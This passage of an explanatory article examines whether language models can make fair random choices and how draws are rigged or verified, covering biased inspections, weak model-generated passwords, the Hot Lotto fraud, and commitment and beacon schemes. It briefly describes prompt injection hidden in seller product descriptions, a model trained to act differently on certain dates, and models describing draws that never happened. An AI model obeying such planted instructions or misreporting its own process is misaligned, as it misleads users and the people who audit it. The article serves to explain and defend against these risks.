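Out of 1,000 attacks, a guard choosing uniformly at random would stop 250, Gemini 3 Flash would stop 34, and the other two models would stop about one each.

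These success rates are calculations that assume the attacker knows the agent's probabilities. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, a rough idea of them would be enough. There is a 94% chance that 20 consecutive inspections would all be of B or C, and an attacker who noticed this and chose A or D would almost always succeed. An attacker might not even need to watch the inspections, because running the same model with a similar prompt could show which options it picks most often.

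The formula also assumes independent draws. It would give 75% for an agent that inspected the servers in rotation, but an attacker who knew which server was inspected last could succeed every time.

### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. A player who picks rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each is easy to beat. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, and so finishes 25 wins ahead per 100 games on average.

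Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100-game matches against ten programs written to exploit patterns in an opponent's play. The programs could see every earlier move by both players, while the model could see none. The programs consistently beat the model when its prompt didn't tell it to choose randomly. When the prompt did, the model still had biases they could exploit. When the model wrote a random string and used it as a seed, its average score was close to zero.

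Self-made seeds therefore helped, but the test couldn't detect any small weakness that remained. Even a perfectly random player's score would typically vary by about 8 points per match, and its average over ten matches by about 2.6. The programs also had only 100 games to learn the model's patterns. An opponent who had already collected thousands of the model's strings would know much more precisely which moves it makes most often. That could matter for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which often started its strings the same way in Guo and colleagues' tests.

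### Passwords

A password has to withstand deliberate guessing. Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of which came up 18 times.

That password has 16 characters, including letters, digits and symbols. Several password-strength calculators estimated that a similar one from the same model had around 100 bits of entropy. These calculators examine only the characters in a single password, so they can't detect that the model keeps producing the same one.

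Irregular estimated the passwords' entropy in two ways. For Claude, it counted how often each character appeared in each position. Capital G came first in 52% of the passwords, and the first character had 2.08 bits of entropy, compared with 6.13 for a uniform choice from 70 characters. A whole password had about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random one. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the token probabilities that OpenAI's service provides. One 20-character password had about 20 bits instead of more than 120, and the model had given its fifteenth character a probability of 99.7%.

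If all possible passwords are equally likely, H bits of entropy means there are 2ᴴ of them. The last column of the table is based on a billion guesses a second.

| Entropy | Possible passwords | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 27 bits | 134 million | 0.13 seconds |
| 98 bits | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10 trillion years |

Claude's passwords are probably even weaker than 27 bits suggests. Adding up the positions treats the characters as independent, whereas the first few characters of Claude's passwords largely determine the rest. Entropy is also an average over all outcomes, while an attacker starts with the likeliest one. Claude's favourite made up 36% of the sample, so an attacker's first guess would be right about a third of the time. (With only 50 requests, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 51%.)

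Passwords can be easy to guess even when the generator's entropy is high. Suppose a generator gave one password 36% of the time and otherwise drew a perfect 98-bit password. Its entropy would be about 64 bits, but an attacker who tried the common password first would succeed 36% of the time. *Min-entropy* reflects this risk because it depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome. For Claude's passwords it is −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits.

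In its comparison, Irregular assumes that the attacker can make unlimited fast guesses, for example against a stolen, weakly protected password database. A website that locks an account after five attempts would stop a search through 134 million passwords, but not an attacker whose first guess is often right.

The attacker needs to know which model wrote the password and roughly what the prompt was. Irregular prompted Claude without the hidden instructions that Anthropic's apps add, so the most common passwords may be different for users of those apps. Raising the temperature to 1, the highest Claude allows, didn't help much, since the most common password still came up twice in ten attempts. Irregular also searched public code for typical fragments of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of matches, some of them in test code. People and coding agents evidently use these passwords,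 but the search doesn't show how many protect anything valuable.

### Who can shift a model's odds

Everything in a prompt can affect the model's probabilities, so anyone who controls part of the prompt may be able to rig an in-model draw. For an assistant that lists four pairs of headphones, several people have some control:

- The developer writes the instructions. A dishonest one could try 20 wordings in private and keep the one that most often puts a favoured product first.
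- Whoever orders the options can use the model's position bias. A seller might rename a product to move it up an alphabetical list.
- Whoever chooses the language can choose among different biases, as GPT 5.1's coin flips showed.
- Sellers supply names and descriptions, which the model reads. A description can even contain a hidden instruction to list that product first, an attack known as *prompt injection*.
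- The company that trains the model can change the odds in every application that uses it, deliberately or through an ordinary update.

Only the last of these requires access to the model itself, and sellers don't need access to the developer's software either. They also don't need to understand why a name or description works, because they can try several and count the results.

### Preference or chance

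A single answer can't show whether a model preferred an option or picked it by chance. Suppose an assistant promises to list four pairs of headphones in random order and puts A first. A fair shuffle would do this 25% of the time, and a model that always favoured A would do it every time, so the result is four times as likely if the model has that bias. Someone who had thought there was a 1% chance of such a bias should now think the chance is still only about 4%.

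A milder preference is harder to detect. If the model puts A first 40% of the time, A comes first only 1.6 times as often as it would under a fair shuffle. Preference and chance then both contribute to every list, so a particular list can't be attributed to just one of them.

A developer whose product came first can truthfully say that a fair shuffle could have produced the same list. The model's explanation isn't reliable evidence either, since models sometimes describe draws that never happened. Someone who rigs a draw that happens only once, such as a raffle, is therefore fairly unlikely to be caught.

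Rigging is just as hard to detect from a single result when external code makes the choice, but code can leave a record of the seed and the program, which other people can run again.

### Where an external draw can be rigged

Sellers can't influence a shuffling function through their product descriptions, but someone with access to the software or its inputs can rig the order in several ways. The table shows how each could help headphones A, which would come first 25% of the time in a fair draw.

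| Point of attack | Example | A's chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Option list | Enter A twice under slightly different names | 40% |
| Weights | Give A twice the weight of each other product | 40% |
| Seed | Try seeds in private and use one that puts A first | 100% |
| Code | Add a line that moves A to the top | 100% |
| Repetition | Draw up to five times and stop when A comes first | 76% |

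In most of these attacks, the random-number generator works correctly, so testing it would not reveal them. Finding a suitable seed takes about four attempts on average. A dishonest developer could also leave product A's strongest competitor off the list, so that the shuffle is fair only among the remaining products. If a model finds the products, its biases can also exclude some of them before any code runs.

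Outsiders can predict some external draws without rigging anything. If a program uses the time in whole seconds as its seed, an attacker who knows the time to within an hour has only 3,600 seeds to try. Python's standard shuffle uses the Mersenne Twister, a generator suitable for simulations but not for security. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive full 32-bit outputs can work out all the later ones. A cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed prevents both kinds of prediction, but it doesn't prevent any of the attacks in the table.

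In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer for Nevada's gambling regulator, rigged slot machines by altering their software to pay out after a particular sequence of coins. He also wrote a program that predicted which numbers a pseudorandom number generator would pick in keno, a game similar to a lottery.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran Hot Lotto and other games for US states. He also wrote the software for the computers that drew the numbers. According to a New York Times article reprinted by Artful Living, each computer was supposed to use a reading from a Geiger counter, which measures radiation, as the seed for a Mersenne Twister.

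The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes what analysts found on that state's machines. An altered file took over the draw when three conditions were met:

1. It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.
2. It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
3. The draw took place after 8 p.m.

The file then calculated new seeds from known facts, such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers. The machine worked normally at all other times.

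Tipton's code made the winning numbers predictable, though it didn't let him choose them. He set a test computer to the date and time of an upcoming draw, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results. For the Hot Lotto draw on 29 December 2010, this reduced the possible combinations from 10,939,383 (about 23 bits of entropy) to a few hundred (about 8 bits). Tipton bought the winning ticket, but the lottery never paid out the $16.5 million jackpot.

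Running the machine thousands of times, as Weir did with the browser ballot, would have revealed nothing on an ordinary day. Only four of the roughly 300 draws in Wisconsin's Megabucks game between late December 2007 and late December 2010 met the conditions. The results of those four didn't look suspicious. The winning numbers on 29 December 2007, for example, were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49.

An outside inspection of the code didn't prevent the fraud, though accounts of how it failed differ. The Wisconsin complaint reports that the file on the machines wasn't the one the association had submitted for inspection. Tipton's accomplice, Robert Rhodes, told investigators that Tipton had boasted of swapping in a file with the same size and *checksum*, a short value used to detect changes. *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016) also cites reports that the change came after a security audit.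 The New York Times article instead implies that an independent laboratory approved code that already contained Tipton's addition. The comparison of the two files is stronger evidence than either man's account, and it supports the version in which the inspected file wasn't the one on the machines.

Investigators identified Tipton because colleagues recognised his voice on a video from the shop that sold the ticket. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors could only theorise that he had used a thumb drive and a program that deleted itself. Iowa had wiped its machines, but Wisconsin had kept its own in storage. Analysts found the altered code on Wisconsin's machines and reproduced the numbers from all four draws. Tipton later confessed, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison. AP's *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam* reports that the scheme cost four states $2.2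 million.

Tipton's case shows that an insider can rig external code for years, but it isn't a reason to let a model make the draw. Someone could also train a model to behave differently on certain dates, and analysts would find the model much harder to understand than Tipton's code.

### How much the same bias matters

External code reduces the number of people who can interfere with a draw, but insiders still have a lot of power to do so. When the model makes the draw, insiders can interfere through the prompt they write, and outsiders can interfere through text the model reads. Developers who use a commercial model usually can't choose the random numbers in its sampler, which makes it harder to search for a seed that gives the result they want. But they can still try different wordings, or ask again, until they like the answer.

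The harm from a biased draw also depends on what the draw is for. Each draw in the next table has the same bias, a total variation distance of 0.05 from uniform.

| Draw | Biased version | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Order of four products | A comes first 30% of the time | 50 extra first places per 1,000 shoppers |
| Server to inspect | One server gets 20% of inspections | Attacks succeed 80% of the time instead of 75% |
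| Coin flip for a bet | Heads comes up 55% of the time | Always betting on heads earns 10% of the stake on average |
| Password | One password comes up 5% of the time | The first guess works for one account in 20 |

For the product list, a bias this small matters little. Nobody gains by guessing the order, and the shopper can still read about all four products. If coming first raised a product's chance of being bought by 10 percentage points, product A would gain about five sales per 1,000 shoppers. A small bias is also acceptable when naming characters in a story or deciding who starts a board game.

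A model's bias won't always be this small, though. When choosing a digit, OLMo-3-7B-Think was 13 times as far from uniform. If a shop has millions of customers, even five sales per 1,000 shoppers may make it worth rigging the list. Those sales certainly matter if the developer has promised sellers or a regulator a random order, as Microsoft did with its browser ballot. A developer who already has the list gains almost nothing by accepting the bias instead of shuffling in code.

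Even mild bias makes a language model unsuitable for generating passwords, encryption keys or gambling results, where a slightly better guess is worth money or access. Security patrols and clinical trials also need draws that nobody can predict, because an attacker or a doctor may act on a good guess. All of these draws should come from a cryptographically secure generator outside the model. Lotteries and raffles with valuable prizes need further safeguards, because the person running the generator may want to cheat.

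## Checking afterwards that a draw was fair

A regulator who wants to know whether the assistant treated all four products equally over a year can count the results. A seller whose headphones came last in one shopper's list may ask whether that draw was fair, but a single list doesn't show whether somebody rigged it. The seller has to find out how the software produced the list.

### How many results a count needs

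Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time. A tester who uses the usual 5% cutoff and wants an 80% chance of catching the bias (80% *power*) needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780 flips

A fair coin flipped 780 times lands heads between 363 and 417 times in about 95% of runs. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time averages 429 heads and exceeds 417 in about 80% of runs. In the other 20%, its count usually falls within the fair coin's range and passes the test, so passing doesn't prove the coin is fair.

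Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of flips:

| Share of heads | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 20,000 |

For the headphones, a tester needs about 610 lists to detect that A comes first 30% of the time instead of 25%.

All the results have to come from the same prompt and model version, so if the provider updates the model after 500 flips, the tester has to start again. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. If a tester checks ten successive versions, all of them fair, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails at the 5% level.

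A count also reveals little about individual draws, so it would not have detected Tipton's altered lottery file, which controlled the results on only a few dates.

### Replaying a model's draw

A developer who lets the model make the draw can record the full prompt, the exact model version, the sampling settings, the token probabilities and the seed. Someone with the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that define it) can then rerun the model with the same seed and compare the tokens.

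The comparison can't require an exact match, because rounding can change the model's scores slightly from run to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times at a temperature of zero.

Their method allows for these differences. It relies on a way of sampling that gives the same probabilities as laying them out along a line. The server adds a random amount to each token's raw score and outputs the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random amounts, and the temperature scales them. Here is how that might look for the toy customer-support agent at a temperature of 1, with made-up random amounts:

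| Token | Raw score | Random amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 2.5 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 1.1 | 2.45 |
| Ask | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Deny | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The verifier calculates the same totals and expects "escalate". If the provider's answer contains "escalate", the gap is 0. If it contains "deny", the gap is 2.45 − (−0.5) = 2.95. Rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal totals, but it can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

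The verifier runs the whole recorded answer through the model in one pass and calculates the gap at every token. Each token's gap depends on the recorded text before it, so an early mismatch doesn't distort the later gaps. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a heavily compressed version of the model, while detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. For the largest model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when honest runs came from different types of hardware.

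The method has several limits:

- The verifier needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.
- The provider has to disclose its sampling code and let the verifier use the same seed.
- The verdict applies to a batch of text. An order of four products takes perhaps a dozen tokens, which is usually too few to judge one list.
- Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it with *speculative decoding*, a common way of speeding up a large model by having a smaller one propose tokens.

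A successful replay shows that the provider used the stated model and sampler, but it doesn't show that the choice was uniform. A model that usually picks 42 will do so again in the replay, and every token will match. A replay also can't rule out that the operator tried several seeds or prompts in private and recorded only the one that put A first, so the seed would have to come from someone else.

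A verifier with access to the model's weights can measure bias better than by counting sampled lists. If the model answers without reasoning first, the verifier can calculate the probability of each of the 24 orders directly, as Ansari did for numbers. This would replace hundreds of sampled lists, though the result would still apply only to that prompt.

For closed models, the provider could prove to an auditor, without handing over the weights, that it ran the model correctly. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider fixes a record of the scores behind each token choice, and an auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones and demands proofs for them. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching the provider. By the same formula, catching a provider that cheats on one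 request in 1,000 would take about 300,000. The method suits catching a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it would almost certainly miss a single rigged raffle.

### What a written trail can prove

If a model writes out its procedure, anyone can read the record without access to the model's weights. Guo and colleagues say that Dual-Seed Comparison, in which a model compares two strings it has written, produces "a fully auditable trail of intermediate steps".

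The claim holds for the arithmetic. A program can recompute every comparison, the binary number and the division, as Guo and colleagues did when they looked for errors. These steps are easier to check than a procedure the model invents itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro got each step right more than 97.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 16 comparisons right in 69% to 84% of its answers, depending on the distribution, and the division right in 59% to 68%.

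However, the argument for fairness assumes that the two strings are independent, which can't be checked from the trail. The first string is already in the model's context when it writes the second. If the first string begins with "k" (code 107), starting the second with a lower-coded character makes the first comparison 1, and starting it with a higher-coded one makes it 0. By choosing all 16 characters this way, a model could force almost any result, and every step would still pass the check.

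Similarly, a program can confirm that a rearranged string contains the same characters as the original, but not that the model rearranged them at random.

Comparing many trails can reveal a pattern, as it did for Claude's pairs of strings, but it requires a long record and can't show whether one particular draw was fair. Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for security or where money is directly at stake.

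### What a log of an external draw needs

For an external draw, the log should contain everything another person needs to run it again:

- the option list, in the order in which it entered the shuffle
- the seed, or the random picks themselves
- the exact version of the shuffling code and the random-number generator
- the resulting order, and the order the shopper saw
- the time and a request number

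Code that takes fresh random bytes from the operating system has no seed to reuse, so it has to log its picks. For a Fisher-Yates shuffle of four products, the log is three small numbers, and a verifier can use them to repeat the swaps by hand.

The log shouldn't reveal a seed that the generator is still using, because readers could then predict later draws. A new seed for each draw avoids this.

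Such a log will reveal honest mistakes, like the faulty shuffle in Microsoft's browser ballot. But it can't rule out fraud, because the operator writes it. An operator can choose an order that puts A first, work out the picks that produce it and log them, and the replay will succeed.

### Publishing the list before the draw

To rule this out, the operator has to finalize the list before anyone knows the random value, and the value has to come from a source the operator doesn't control.

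The operator commits to the list by publishing a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a value without revealing it. The fingerprint usually comes from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 64 characters ("abc" becomes ba7816bf...). Nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same fingerprint, so the operator can't replace the list later. If the list has to stay secret at first, the operator adds a long random string to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could fingerprint every likely list and see which one matched.

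The random value can come from a *public randomness beacon*, a service that publishes new random values at set times for anyone to use and check. The beacon drand publishes a value every three seconds. Several organisations produce each value jointly, and nobody can predict or change the next one unless enough of them collude.

The draw then works as follows:

1. The operator fixes the option list, the shuffling code and the exact beacon value to use, for example the first one after noon.
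2. Before noon, the operator publishes the fingerprint of all this somewhere that records the time and that the operator can't alter.
3. At noon, everyone waits for the beacon value.
4. The code hashes the fingerprint and the beacon value together to get a seed.
5. The code shuffles the list with that seed.
6. The operator publishes the list, the code and the result. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, look up the beacon value and repeat the shuffle.

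In a toy version with four-digit numbers, suppose the fingerprint of the list A, B, C, D is 5821 and the beacon publishes 7096. Simple addition can stand in for the hash, which gives a seed of 12,917. The code gets its picks by dividing by 4, then dividing the whole-number result by 3, and then dividing that by 2:

| Division | Result | Remainder | Pick | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
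| 12,917 ÷ 4 | 3,229 | 1 | Position 2 | A, D, C, B |
| 3,229 ÷ 3 | 1,076 | 1 | Position 2 | A, C, D, B |
| 1,076 ÷ 2 | 538 | 0 | Position 1 | C, A, D, B |

The final order is C, A, D, B. The operator had to publish 5821 before anyone knew 7096, so there was no way to choose a list that would put A first. (The toy version is very slightly uneven, because 10,000 possible beacon values don't divide equally among 24 orders. Real seeds are so large that the effect is negligible, and the code can discard the few values that cause it.)

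This procedure would also have exposed Tipton's change to the Hot Lotto software. The lottery could have published a fingerprint of the inspected code, closed ticket sales and then taken its seed from a beacon. On the dates when Tipton's file altered the draw, anyone who ran the inspected code with that seed would almost certainly have got different numbers from the ones the machine drew.

The main ideas are older than language models. RFC 3797, a 2004 document by Donald Eastlake, describes how to select committee members at random for an internet standards body. The organisers publish the pool of candidates and announce which public random inputs will decide the selection before those inputs exist. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) combines commitments with fair random choices to oversee automated decisions in general. Its aim is to show that an authority applied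 its announced rules consistently, and it uses the US diversity visa lottery as an example.

### Trying again until the result suits

A commitment alone doesn't show that the draw was fair. If the operator skips the beacon and computes the seed from the list's fingerprint, adding a space after a product name changes the fingerprint and therefore the order. The operator can try different versions in private and publish one that puts A first, and the published fingerprint and the shuffle will both still pass verification.

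Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how quickly such retries can be made. They study proofs that a provider ran a language model correctly. Proving the whole calculation takes a great deal of computation, so the provider commits to the intermediate results of every stage and then proves only a few randomly selected stages. If the selection depends only on the provider's own commitments, a dishonest provider can fake a result and keep changing it until the selection misses the affected stages. On GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, which allows 80 attempts a second.

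Their remedy is for an outsider to supply a random value after the provider has committed, and for the service to accept only one commitment per request. That stops the retries, but a small random sample will still usually miss a single false stage. In their largest test, on Llama-2-70B, the chance of catching one was only 3 in 161. The model also always took its most probable token, so the proof didn't cover a random draw.

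A beacon prevents private retries because the operator can't know its value in advance. But the operator can still register many commitments beforehand, wait for the beacon and reveal only the one with the best result. With ten hidden registrations, the chance that at least one puts A first is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates how much a company can improve its odds in an audit by choosing among several random draws. In the paper's example, a company holds 1,000 private records, ten of them bad, and an auditor receives a random 10%. The sample has a 35% chance of containing no bad records. If the company secretly registers five versions of the same records and reveals only the draw that suits it best, that chance rises to 88%.

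To prevent this, the auditor and the company agree on a name for the draw beforehand. Several independent servers record the commitments, and each accepts only one per name. The auditor requires a receipt from every server for the same commitment, so if at least one server is honest, a second commitment can't get all the receipts it needs.

The company could still abandon a draw if it dislikes the result. It sees the beacon value as soon as everyone else does, so it could blame a server failure and ask to start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor check directly with the servers what they recorded. If any server holds a properly signed commitment under the agreed name, that draw counts, and the company fails the audit unless it can produce the full set of receipts and the selected records.

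This rule is strict because a genuine technical fault also fails the audit. In one set of 140 trials with deliberate delays, 14 commitments didn't reach all three servers in time. Using a later beacon value would allow more time for delivery.

Even these rules depend on knowing who is taking part. If the operator can invent new names or identities and the auditor accepts them, each one gives the operator another draw. For the headphones, the name could be the date plus a request number that the operator doesn't choose.

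Participants could also make the random value themselves instead of relying on a beacon. Each of the four sellers would commit to a secret number, then all four would reveal their numbers and code would combine them into a seed. But the last seller to reveal can calculate the result first and refuse to reveal if it is unfavourable. In *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026) address this by adding the fingerprint of a future blockchain block, which doesn't exist until the deadline for revealing. If a participant doesn't reveal their number, the draw goes ahead using their original commitment in its place. They acknowledge that whoever produces the block may still have some influence, for example by leaving out certain participants' numbers.

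### Draws that have to stay secret for a while

Once the beacon publishes its value, anyone who knows the list and the code can work out the result. That is fine for a raffle, but it could let an attacker learn which server a security agent will inspect next.

The operator can add a secret random value, commit to it before the beacon value appears, and reveal it only after the inspections. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a similar idea from the computer scientist Ed Felten. In his scheme, airport security commits to a random value each morning before the checkpoint opens. At the end of the day, the public can check that this value determined who was searched, rather than officers picking people by their looks.

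Passwords are an exception, because nobody should publish one or the value that produced it. Outsiders can inspect the code that generates passwords, but they can't replay a particular result.

### What the replay can't check

All of these checks start from the list the operator committed to, so they can't show that the list was the right one. If the operator left out A's strongest competitor or entered A twice, the fingerprint will still match and the shuffle will still be correct. Sellers can look for their own products once the operator publishes the list, but a seller the model never found may not know there was a list to check.

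The operator can include the descriptions in the commitment, which prevents anyone from rewriting them after the draw, but someone still has to read them to judge whether they are fair.

The shopper's screen may also differ from the published result. The website could place an advertisement for A above the list, or a model could rearrange the products while writing its answer. If each answer shows its request number, shoppers can look up the draw and compare it with what they saw.

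### When the trouble is worth it

The computing takes little time. For 100,000 records, Karamuk and colleagues' software took 200 milliseconds to create the individual commitments and another 119 to check a receipt. The larger burdens are waiting for the beacon and arranging independent servers, agreed names and people to do the checking, since a published fingerprint can't reveal cheating unless someone checks it.

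Someone choosing a restaurant or deciding who starts a board game doesn't even need a log. A shop that lists four pairs of headphones can use a standard shuffle and keep an ordinary log to help it find mistakes and answer complaints.

If the shop has promised sellers a random order, it can make the lists checkable without a separate commitment for each shopper. Each morning it commits to the product list, the code and a secret value, then waits for one beacon value. For each shopper, the code hashes the secret and beacon values with the next request number to get a new seed. At the end of the day the shop reveals the secret, and any seller can recompute every list. The shop has to assign request numbers in sequence, because otherwise it could skip numbers that put A lower in the list.

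The full system of independent servers and agreed names makes sense when a single result is valuable and the operator has a reason to cheat, as in a lottery with a large prize or an audit that a company wants to pass. In those cases, people who could lose from a rigged draw have a reason to check it.
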